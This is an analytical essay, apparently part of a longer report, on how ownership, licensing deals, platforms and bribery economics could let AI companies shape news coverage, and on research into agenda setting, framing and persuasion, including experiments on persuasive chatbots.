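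An outlet that publishes the story earns money from the audience it attracts. The story can earn at most a, and if m outlets publish it, each gets a/m, so an outlet that publishes alone gets all of a. The politician gains r from staying in office, minus whatever she has paid. To give an outlet a favour worth $1, she has to spend τ dollars, and τ is high where laws or the risk of prosecution make favours harder to deliver.

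A government can do a newspaper owner a favour through policy instead of cash. For example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers until 2003, and a government could benefit the group by restricting car imports from Asia.

Silence is expensive because each outlet knows that if all the others keep quiet, it can have the story to itself. It will therefore refuse any offer worth less than a, even though it would earn only a/n if all n outlets published. The politician has to spend τa on each outlet, or nτa altogether, and this is worthwhile only if it comes to no more than r. So the press is captured when

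n ≤ r/(τa)

and independent when there are more outlets than that. She pays all of them or none, because in the model a single honest outlet is enough to inform every voter.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company with a secret, with r as the amount the company would lose if the secret came out. Suppose that loss is $90 million, the story could earn $10 million from audiences, and τ is 2. Silencing one outlet costs $20 million. Silencing four would cost $80 million, which is less than the company would lose, but silencing five would cost $100 million, so with five outlets it doesn't try and the public finds out. Each of the five earns only $2 million from the story, a tenth of what silencing it would have cost.

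There is some evidence that the press is expensive to bribe. According to his own records, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Fujimori, paid the media about a hundred times as much in bribes as he paid judges and politicians.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. The gap was similar between countries where a few owners dominated the newspaper market and countries where they didn't. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and say it can't establish cause. A ruler who stays in office for decades has time to take over the newspapers, which would produce the same pattern.

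The model is about hiding proof of something, so it fits some AI stories much better than others. It could apply to a leaked memo, a concealed accident or an AI system with secret loyalties. But much of the evidence that power is concentrating is public. Paying outlets to suppress Nvidia's share of the chip market, for example, would be pointless, and the model doesn't cover how reporters frame that figure.

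### When the interested party owns the outlet

Besley and Prat treat ownership mainly as a factor that changes τ, which represents how hard it is for a government to influence an outlet. They expect state-owned outlets to be the easiest to influence, unless they have real protection like the BBC's. An outlet owned by a larger business group is also fairly easy to influence, because a government can do the group a favour in one of its other businesses. A private company with many shareholders is the hardest to influence.

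This covers a government that wants something from an owner. The paper doesn't work through the case where the owner is the one with the secret, but its logic extends to it easily. If the AI company owns one of the five outlets, it doesn't need to bribe that outlet and gives up only the $2 million that the outlet would have earned from the story. Silencing the other four costs $80 million, so the total is $82 million, which is less than the $90 million at stake. If the company owned none of the outlets, a merger between two of them would also make silence affordable, because the company would have only four owners to pay.

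In the model, an owner who silences only his own newsroom gains nothing, since the other four outlets publish anyway. In practice he might gain a little, because many people see only one or two outlets. He can also influence the news without suppressing a story, by appointing an editor who shares his views or cutting the staff who do investigations. In one extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and the politician pays off only the ones that spend the most, because the rest rarely find anything she would want to hide. She would therefore not need to pay off a newsroom that had cut its investigators.

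### Owners with a stake in AI

Bezos is the executive chair of Amazon, one of the three companies that control most of the world's AI computing capacity. He has openly changed the Washington Post's opinion pages. In 2024 he blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris for president, and in February 2025 the opinion section announced it would argue for "personal liberties and free markets".

The New Republic's *Jeff Bezos’s Washington Post Is Obsessed With Union-Bashing* counts 11 unsigned editorials about labour unions in the first ten months of 2026, all of them hostile. Amazon was fighting unions at its warehouses during the same months. The magazine says the Post's editorial board had shown little interest in unions as of 2024. That year, Bezos challenged anyone "to find one instance" in which he had pressed his own interests on the paper.

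The editorials don't disprove that. An editorial board chosen for its belief in free markets would probably criticise unions whoever owned the paper, and *The New Republic*, a left-leaning magazine, concedes that the writers may simply have guessed what Bezos wanted. But an owner who can choose the board has little need to give it orders, and readers get the same editorials either way.

The Daily Beast's *Washington Post Legend Tears Into Bezos for Bowing to Trump* reports that even Bob Woodward says Bezos has not directly interfered in the Post's news stories. Woodward, who helped uncover Watergate and is still an associate editor at the paper, attacks Bezos in a memoir for cutting staff and deferring to Trump. Matt Murray, the executive editor, also says Bezos has not directly interfered, but Woodward's word counts for more because Murray works for Bezos and has an obvious reason to defend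 him.

The Post's finances may matter more than any instruction from Bezos. It lost about $100 million in 2024 and more than that in 2025, according to TheWrap's *Can the Washington Post Cut Its Way to Profit?* In Besley and Prat's model, outlets that earn a lot from their audiences are hard to capture. A paper that can't cover its costs survives only as long as its owner is willing to cover the losses. Murray said in November 2026 that the Post was close to breaking even, which should make it less dependent on Bezos and may make it freer to publish a damaging story about Amazon. But it got there partly through layoffs in February, which cut more than 300 journalists, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Taps Alex Wallace as COO in Profitability Push*. With a smaller newsroom, the paper may be less likely to find such a story.

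CBS and CNN have had the same owner since 6 October 2026, when Paramount completed its $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. PBS News' *After tumultuous fight, Paramount completes takeover of Warner Bros* (2026) notes that a handful of companies already dominated the industry. David Ellison is chief executive of Skydance, which controlled Paramount before the purchase. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which rents computing capacity to AI companies.

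Most of the worry about this deal concerns the government rather than AI. Grantham-Philips (2026) recounts in *CNN now has a new owner* that Paramount agreed in 2025 to pay Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit over the editing of *60 Minutes*, and that federal regulators approved its sale to Skydance a few weeks later. Approving a merger is the kind of favour Besley and Prat had in mind, because a government gives up little by granting it and the owner can gain billions. The order of events doesn't prove that anyone made a trade. Ellison says Skydance has not talked to any political leader about news, beyond saying that it wants to be in the business of truth and trust. But if an owner wanted to please this administration, coverage of AI would be one way to do it, since Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax.

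Twelve states had sued to stop the merger. They settled on terms that include a "News Editorial Independence Board" of five experienced journalists, who will resolve disputes between the two newsrooms and management. The company, which Ellison chairs, has 180 days to set up the board. The company's directors will choose the five journalists, who will report to those directors. Colorado and Washington State refused to sign the part of the settlement that creates the board. Mark Thompson, who stays on as CNN's editor-in-chief, told his staff that he had "real confidence" in the new owners' support for independent news.

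CNN and CBS have the same parent company but still have separate editors, so we could count them as one outlet or two. In the model, they count as two only if Ellison can't overrule both editors. J. Christopher Hamilton of Syracuse University told Grantham-Philips that the real question is whether their independence survives once it becomes costly for the parent company, and nobody could know that within weeks of the sale.

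Skydance's investors are buying news outlets too. RedBird Capital Partners, which has committed $6 billion to Skydance, completed its purchase of a majority stake in Puck in November. Puck is a subscription site read by powerful people in Hollywood, in Washington and on Wall Street. Puck says it will keep its editorial independence, but TheWrap's *Who Wants to Own the News?* reports that some media executives worry about conflicts of interest because RedBird's founder is close to Ellison.

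### OpenAI's talk show

OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, is the simplest case, because the owner is itself an AI company. OpenAI announced the purchase on 2 April 2026. TBPN is a live show that two entrepreneurs host for three hours every weekday. It has only about 70,000 viewers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN*, but they include many of the people who run technology companies. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) gives a reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and describes the purchase as an attempt to change an increasingly negative story about AI.

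OpenAI promised in a staff memo that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. In the same memo, which Mint's *OpenAI expands into media with TBPN acquisition* quotes at length, OpenAI put the show under Chris Lehane, its head of public affairs, and said the team would also help with the company's communications and marketing. It would be hard for the hosts to keep that work separate from the show.

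OpenAI is also closing the show's advertising business, which earned $5 million in 2025 and expected $30 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*. This could free the hosts from sponsors, but advertising would also have rewarded them for attracting a larger audience with a story that embarrassed OpenAI. In Besley and Prat's terms, OpenAI has set *a*, the financial reward for attracting an audience, close to zero. The show's main remaining protection is OpenAI's promise of independence.

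Lehane responds that the show is useful to OpenAI only if people regard it as independent. He has a point, since a talk show that everyone dismissed as advertising would be a poor use of a few hundred million dollars. But his argument applies better to small criticisms than to serious ones, because hosts who tease OpenAI every week will seem independent even if they leave out a serious story that viewers have no way to notice is missing. Sam Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us". They may not need to, because technology executives already considered TBPN friendlier than the mainstream press before OpenAI bought it.

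OpenAI also pointed out that large companies have long owned news outlets, citing the American television networks and Bloomberg News. People have worried about conflicts of interest at those outlets for just as long.

### What happened when Sinclair bought local stations

The best evidence that a new owner can change the news comes from local television. In the summer of 2017, Sinclair Broadcast Group bought 14 stations from the Bonten Group. Martin and McCrain, in *Local News and National Politics*, compared what those stations broadcast before and after the sale with what other stations in the same markets broadcast over the same months. They used viewing figures for 743 stations and about 7.4 million transcript segments, according to their summary for LSE (2019).

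The comparison with other stations matters because 2017 was an eventful year in Washington, and every station might have covered more national politics. In an invented example, national politics rises from 12% to 16% of the news at a station Sinclair bought and from 12% to 13% at its competitors. The station would probably have had the same one-point rise without the sale, so the estimated effect of the sale is the other three percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale.

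The actual effect was also about three percentage points, an increase of roughly a quarter over the average station. Martin and McCrain report in *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news* that most of that time came from local politics, which the stations covered about 10% less. The stations' language also moved to the right relative to their competitors'.

The vast majority of existing viewers kept watching after the change. The Journalist's Resource reports that the stations lost viewers in areas that leaned Democratic and gained a few in areas that leaned Republican. Sinclair may still have benefited financially, since making one national report for many stations is cheaper than sending a reporter to each town hall. Martin and McCrain's result therefore shows that the owner changed the news, but not how much of the motive was political and how much was to save money.

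Washington Post readers reacted more strongly when Bezos blocked the Harris endorsement than Sinclair's viewers did when their stations added national news, and Post subscriptions fell. One likely reason is that Bezos's decision was widely known, while Sinclair's viewers would have had to notice a few more minutes of national news each week.

None of this was about AI, and 14 stations under one company are a small sample, so other owners may behave differently. But the loss of local political coverage matters for how people learn about AI companies. A county board decides whether to approve a data centre, and a station that has dropped its county coverage won't report what the developer promised the board. Local newspapers are also disappearing. In the past year about 170 American papers closed or merged with another, and more than 425 changed hands, according to Northwestern University figures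 cited by TheWrap. In a town with one surviving newspaper, a developer with something to hide would need to satisfy only one publisher.

### Licences and lawsuits

AI companies also pay news organisations directly. OpenAI (2025) announced that, under an agreement with the Guardian's publisher, ChatGPT would show users extended summaries of Guardian articles, with attribution and links, and the Guardian would give its staff a business version of ChatGPT. The announcement does not mention the Guardian's coverage of AI, as we should expect, since no reputable newspaper would sign a contract that did.

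A licence fee might still give a publisher a motive to stay silent if it depends on the money and fears that the AI company won't renew. The fee doesn't buy silence if the money arrives whatever the publisher prints. Licences also differ from ownership because one AI company can have them with dozens of publishers at once, and judging by the model, paying only a few outlets achieves little.

Publishers seem to have noticed their weak position. In November 2026, Murray announced that the Washington Post was joining SPUR, a coalition of publishers writing shared standards for how AI systems use journalism. White (2026), in *Washington Post Joins Spur and Nears Breakeven*, reports him saying that publishers' separate deals with technology companies "have not helped the industry". Murray was complaining about business terms, but collective standards could also protect editors, because a company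 would find it harder to penalise one critical newspaper if it had to deal with all newspapers on the same terms.

Other publishers have sued AI companies, which gives them the opposite motive. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and stands to gain if the public comes to see AI companies as thieves. Lawsuits can also lead to licences. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo settled its case against OpenAI in exchange for a commercial agreement.

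The Wall Street Journal looked friendlier towards AI than the New York Times in the articles from 2021 and 2022 that Vicsek and colleagues examined, perhaps because the Journal writes mainly for investors. Those articles appeared before the Journal's owner signed a licence with OpenAI in 2024 and before the Times went to court. Simply comparing the two papers' coverage today would therefore mean blaming the licence for a difference that already existed.

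Barakat's sample, taken from the three months after the Times sued OpenAI, shows that the paper still relied on industry sources. Publishers' lawyers and reporters usually work separately.

Martin and McCrain's method would give a much better test. A researcher could measure a newspaper's coverage before and after it signed with OpenAI, and compare the change with that at similar papers that signed no deal. Comparing the same newspaper's coverage of OpenAI and its rivals would be better still. If the Guardian's coverage of OpenAI became gentler after February 2025 but its coverage of Google and Anthropic didn't, a general change in mood about AI couldn't explain the difference. Stories that the paper never published would be hard to detect.

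An owner's influence is well documented at Sinclair's stations and on the Post's opinion pages. For the Post's news coverage, CNN and TBPN, the public evidence described here shows only that the owners have the opportunity to influence coverage and have promised not to. Although such promises are easy to make, breaking one could harm the owner, because reporters talk to each other and a killed story tends to come out elsewhere.

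### Platforms and assistants

A newspaper's owner has influence over that newspaper, but a company that runs a social network, search engine or AI assistant can affect how many people see every newspaper's articles. Several of these companies also build AI. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Google owns YouTube and the leading search engine, and Musk controls X and the company that makes Grok.

A platform could make it cheaper to silence news outlets by showing a story to fewer people. In the earlier example, a story that could earn $10 million cost $20 million per outlet to suppress, and the company could afford to silence four outlets at most. If a platform showed the story to half as many people, the story would earn only $5 million. Silencing an outlet would then cost $10 million, and the company could afford to silence nine. The platform could do this without paying any outlet or removing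 anything, and the reporters might never learn why so few people had read their work. This example, again, shows only that a platform would have the opportunity. Proving that one had done this to a story about its own AI would take internal records or a careful outside test.

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, an annual survey in dozens of countries, 54% of Americans had used social media or video platforms for news in the previous week, compared with 50% for television and 48% for news sites and apps.

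AI chatbots are a much smaller but growing source of news. Worldwide, the share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in the 2026 edition, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Only 44% of these users trust the news they get. Fewer than one in twenty people surveyed therefore both use chatbots for news and trust what they get, so news from chatbots can't yet account for much of what the public thinks of AI companies.

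They could matter more later, because an assistant usually gives one answer in its own words, while a search engine lists headlines from different outlets and lets the reader see where they disagree. If someone asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI has too much power, even a fair answer depends on choices that OpenAI made about sources and tone. The Apex story, in which personal AI advisers defend their makers' merger, is an extreme version of this. But The Decoder notes that chatbots can also explain complicated subjects and introduce people to a wider range of views. Someone who has never read an article about chip markets might well ask an assistant about them.

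Besley and Prat's most reassuring assumption, that one honest outlet can inform every voter, looks weakest when people avoid or distrust the news. In the 2025 *Digital News Report*, about four in ten people across the countries surveyed said they sometimes or often avoided the news, and only four in ten said they trusted most news most of the time. People who avoid the news may never hear about a damaging story, however many outlets publish it. Others may hear about it but assume that the newspaper has its own reasons for attacking an AI company, which is not an unreasonable suspicion if the newspaper is suing that company.

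## What coverage does to attention and opinion

A newspaper can resist pressure from its owner and an AI company's lawyers, publish a damaging story, and still change nobody's mind. If it runs articles for a month on how one company came to dominate the market for AI chips, a reader might think about the company more often without changing her opinion of it, an effect researchers call agenda setting. She might start judging the company by its political influence instead of its share price, which is a framing effect. Or the articles might persuade her that the company has too much power.

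Researchers measure agenda setting by asking people to name the most important problems and checking whether the answers follow the news. To measure framing, they give randomly assigned groups the same facts with a different emphasis, then compare the groups' judgments and the reasons they give. They measure persuasion by comparing how often people agree with a statement when they have seen a message and when they haven't.

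Persuasion is probably the least important effect of news coverage of AI companies' power. In a CBS News poll, 78% of Americans said the companies wanted more power, so an article making that claim would mostly repeat what people already believe. But few people raise the subject themselves. To turn this belief into a sense of crisis, coverage would have to make people think about it more often or give it more weight when they vote.

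### A near-perfect correlation

In the classic study of agenda setting, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters hadn't firmly decided how to vote, and each was asked to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television networks gave to each issue. The correlation between the media's emphasis on the issues and the voters' was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

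McCombs and Shaw were testing a remark by the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' list of issues matched the news as a whole more closely than it matched the news about their preferred candidate. This suggests that voters hadn't simply picked out the stories that suited them.

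However, the 0.967 correlation covers only the five main issues listed in the tables, and a high correlation can arise by chance much more easily with five issues than with fifty. McCombs and Shaw also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so they couldn't show that the people who read most about crime also worried most about it. They wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda setting.

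This correlation could have other explanations. Editors might cover what their readers already care about, or a war might both worry voters and fill the newspapers. McCombs and Shaw replied that journalists and their audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy, and that none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. They also argued that voters had almost no way to follow a presidential campaign except through the media.

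That last argument works well for some AI stories and badly for others. Hardly anyone could have learned about the attack on Hugging Face except from the news, either directly or through a friend. But people who live next to a data centre can hear the noise for themselves. If coverage of data centres and anger about them rise together, the data centres could have caused both. The influence of AI companies over government is more like the attack, because few people see it firsthand.

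Experiments can rule out these other explanations. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder had residents of New Haven watch television newscasts every day for a week. The researchers had secretly added stories about weaknesses in American defence to the newscasts that some of the residents saw. By the end of the week, those people rated defence as a more important problem than they had before. Because the researchers had chosen the stories, neither world events nor the viewers' own interests could explain the change.

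### Choosing the week at random

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent years persuading American news outlets to let them decide when to publish articles for their experiments. Forty-eight outlets took part, most of them small. For each experiment, the researchers chose a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and a group of two to five outlets. The journalists chose a specific subject within that area and wrote their articles as usual. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose which week the articles would appear.

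Because the publication week was chosen at random, any consistent difference in what people discussed must have come from the articles. Twitter posts about the broad policy area rose by 19% on the day after publication, according to MediaShift (2017). Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 additional posts, which King and colleagues report as an increase of about 62.7%.

That percentage compares a week's extra posts with an average day's volume, so spread over seven days the increase is about 9%. This is roughly one additional post for every 25,000 Americans, which is still a large effect for about three small outlets publishing one article each. The effect was similar for men and women and for supporters of both parties.

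The Harvard Gazette reports that the articles could also shift the balance of opinion in the posts by several percentage points. This could happen without changing anyone's mind, if people who already agreed with an article were more likely to post after reading it. A politician watching social media would see the same shift either way.

None of the 11 policy areas was AI, but the result suggests that a few small outlets could get people talking about AI companies' lobbying if they all published on it in the same week and their audience was willing to discuss it. The journalists in the experiment chose subjects they expected to interest people at any time and avoided breaking news, so we don't know how much discussion an article about lobbying would prompt in a week when a war or a hack dominated the news.

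### Learning a fact without changing an opinion

King later joined an experiment on what individual readers take from the news. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, billed as Germany's largest news site. Visitors who agreed to take part saw what looked like the normal home page with one story changed. Some read a true story that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others read a false one that it had risen for the fifth year in a row. As soon as visitors clicked or scrolled, the researchers asked them three questions, then told those who had seen the false story that it was false.

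After reading one headline and a few sentences, 68.5% of those who saw the true story said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. This gap of 33.3 percentage points overstates how much someone learns from a true story compared with reading nothing about crime, because the false story pushed its readers toward the wrong answer.

The story had almost no effect on opinions. People who read that crime was rising felt about as safe walking alone after dark as those who read that it was falling, and were no more likely to support facial recognition in public places. Experiments with stories about unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, each involving between 3,251 and 4,296 people, produced similar results.

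Some of these opinion questions were only loosely connected to the story. A national crime figure, for example, gives people little reason to feel differently about their own street, which they already know. But the unemployment experiment measured whether people thought the German economy was strong. That opinion should depend on how many people are out of work, yet the effect was also close to zero.

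If the same is true of AI, someone could read that three companies control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, remember it correctly, and feel no differently about any of them. The experiment can't show what would happen after months of such stories, because each person saw one story once.

The researchers also ran the same stories as advertisements from TruthExpress.de, an outlet they had invented. The difference in knowledge about crime was still 23.7 points. An AI company could therefore teach readers a convenient fact just by buying advertising space, without owning a newspaper or influencing an editor.

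### Independent television in Russia

Media that people used for months have had much larger effects on voting. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) examines Russia's 1999 parliamentary elections, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government and about three quarters of the population could receive it. Among places that were similar in size and other measured ways, it was more or less an accident which ones had a signal, so the researchers could compare the votes of places with and without NTV.

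They estimated that NTV lowered the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some people may have lost faith in the government without finding anyone they preferred. In a 2009 working paper with the same title, Enikolopov and colleagues reported that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more effect on retired people, who watched much more television than people with jobs.

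The study depends on the assumption that places with and without a signal didn't differ in some way the researchers failed to measure. They checked this partly by using individuals' voting intentions from a month before the election. NTV viewers became more likely to support the opposition than non-viewers who had started with the same intentions.

Americans can choose among many independent outlets, so adding or removing one should matter less. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used a similar method to study the spread of Fox News, which cable companies had introduced in some American towns but not others by 2000. They estimated that Fox raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. That is less than a tenth of NTV's effect on the Russian government's party, although Fox was new and many people with access didn't watch it.

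In Besley and Prat's model of bribery, one honest outlet is enough to inform every voter. NTV was close to a real example, and its effect suggests that a country's last independent outlet can matter a great deal. By the same reasoning, when an AI company buys one American talk show, viewers lose little that they couldn't find elsewhere.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

People choose their news, so we can't tell from a survey whether Fox News makes its viewers conservative or conservatives prefer Fox News. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got around this by paying people to change channels. They recruited 763 regular Fox viewers, who typically watched about 14 hours of it a week, according to Fortune (2022). CJR (2022) reports that they offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them regularly to check that they did. Those offered money averaged nearly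 six hours of CNN a week. The experiment lasted for most of September 2020, when Covid-19 and the presidential campaign dominated the news.

Nine in ten of the viewers were Republicans, but *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published study, indicates that watching CNN moved their views towards the centre. They learned things that Fox had barely covered, and they changed their minds about which issues mattered. They were about 11 percentage points less likely than the others to say that the president should focus on violent protests rather than on the coronavirus. This is a large agenda-setting effect among committed partisans.

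Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the change to "partisan coverage filtering". As Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, networks choose what to report according to whether it helps their side. A channel's reports can all be true and still leave viewers unaware of facts that hurt its side. An outlet that wanted to protect an AI company could likewise report the company's new products accurately every week and never mention its lobbying.

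When the payments stopped, however, most people went back to Fox, and a survey about two months later found that most of the changes had disappeared. According to PolitiFact, Broockman told a conference audience that partisan media are powerful partly because their viewers don't want to watch anything else. The same reluctance would limit any attempt to alarm the public about AI companies through channels that people don't already watch.

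### Same event, different emphasis

The best-known framing experiments aren't about technology either. In 1997, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two real television reports about the same Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies. They gave more weight to free speech, though they had learned nothing more favorable about the Klan.

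A news report could frame a data centre in much the same way, by stressing the construction jobs, the electricity it will use, or the advantage it gives one company over its rivals. A viewer who cares about all three could support or oppose the data centre depending on which one she has just heard about.

Outside a laboratory, people often hear more than one side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman later found that a frame has much less effect when people also hear an equally strong one for the opposite view. This is one reason to expect smaller framing effects in a heated campaign over a local data centre than in an experiment. If most reporters present the growth of AI companies as business news and few people object, that frame should have more influence.

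### Headlines about extinction

Many critics share Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms, and some add that the distraction suits the companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their subject would differ between groups.

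The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are modest increases, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

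One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment had more participants, and the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least straight after reading.

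The rating scales make distraction hard to detect, though. Someone can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a newspaper has only one lead story and a legislator has time for only a few bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, also separates these questions. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects research funding, which experts are heard and what regulators work on.

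None of the three sets of headlines was about the power of AI companies. The second experiment included a question about how powerful people think AI is, but someone who thinks AI is powerful may have no view on who controls it. The experiments therefore can't show whether news about runaway AI agents makes people worry less about the companies. But they suggest that fear of one danger from AI doesn't necessarily reduce concern about another.

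Campaigners want to know what message will get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message describes a more personal harm, such as job loss, damaged relationships or poor mental health.

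Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, and the test supports the kind of campaign it might want to run. People can also say a message concerns them without doing anything about it. But if the argument is right, a warning about "concentration of power" would have much the same weakness as one about extinction, since both sound remote. Campaigners might do better to talk about an employer who can't switch AI suppliers, or a county that signed away its right to discuss a data centre in public.

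### An experiment on messages about power

Researchers could test a message about power directly by writing several versions of one news report, for instance about the break-in at Hugging Face. One version would stress how few companies can run systems capable of such an attack, another the danger of losing control of AI agents, and another the jobs that such agents might replace. A control group would read about something unrelated. The versions would need to be the same length and about equally alarming, because otherwise the most frightening one might have the largest effect whatever its subject. Researchers could check the level of alarm on a separate group beforehand.

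The order of the questions would matter too. The researchers should ask an open question about the country's problems first, before they mention AI again. They could then invite people to do something that takes effort, such as writing to their representative about any issue they choose.

An experiment like this needs many participants, because so few people name AI companies' power without prompting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

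n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups who name the problem. Suppose 2% of the control group name it and the report about power doubles that to 4%. Then n is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384)/0.0004, or about 1,140. If half of them dropped out before a second survey a month later, each group would have to start with about 2,300 people, which makes 9,200 for all four. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that, so the cost isn't prohibitive.

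Some participants should also read a reply from the companies, since competing frames weaken each other and the companies would certainly reply. The researchers would have to distinguish corporate power from government power.

### Persuasion by AI systems

People now get information from chatbots as well as from news organisations, and chatbots can argue back. Few people get their news from chatbots yet, but the evidence on how well chatbots persuade is unusually good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with that of people who had chatted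 to an AI about something unpolitical.

The first experiment compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

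The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached for two days. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people's opinions changed.

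Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people whose AI partner had told them more falsehoods were hardly more likely to suspect it. If people can't spot the errors themselves, they depend on the company that trained the AI to prevent them.

The AI systems also did better at raising money. An AI working from facts about what a donation achieves persuaded people to give an extra 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

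Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

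The researchers think that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in two ways. Rich companies and governments might get better systems than anyone else, and even if everyone had equal access, developers would still decide which positions their systems argue for. The researchers also think small charities and grassroots campaigners might benefit, because they could afford systems as persuasive as their opponents'. Which effect is stronger depends on prices and company policies, which the experiments didn't test.

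These results show what an AI can do when it is instructed to persuade and people are paid to talk to it for about 14 minutes, but they don't show that ordinary assistants nudge people towards their makers' interests. Few people would spend that long on an argument about competition law in their own time, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day may spend far longer with it than any participant did.

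### Repetition

In these studies, small effects on opinion mostly come from a single exposure, and large ones from exposure that lasted for weeks or from a conversation. Part of the reason may be that effects build up. Suppose each week's coverage moves opinion by e points, and a share r of the existing change survives to the following week. If the effects simply add together, then after many weeks the total approaches

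e / (1 − r).

In a hypothetical example, a weekly story moves opinion by half a point, and 80% of the change survives each week. The total effect levels off at 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 points, which is five times the effect of one story. If the coverage then stops, less than half a point remains after eight weeks. The effect of a single story would be too small to detect in most surveys, but a researcher who studied a town after a year of this coverage would find an effect large enough to report.

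Real effects don't add up this neatly, because people get bored and a tenth article on the same subject changes less than the first. But the calculation helps explain why a home page story in Germany had no effect on opinions while a Russian television channel moved almost 9% of the vote. It also suggests that one investigation into an AI company's political influence, however good, will do little to make the public think about the subject six months later unless other reporters keep returning to it.

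### Distrust without hostile coverage

People don't seem to take their opinions of AI companies straight from the news. Business people have supplied a large share of the sources in AI coverage, and several studies found its tone favourable or neutral. Yet few Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and young adults have become more distrustful. The share of people confident that AI companies will protect personal data also fell from 50% in 2023 to 47% in 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The guarded engagement loop*.

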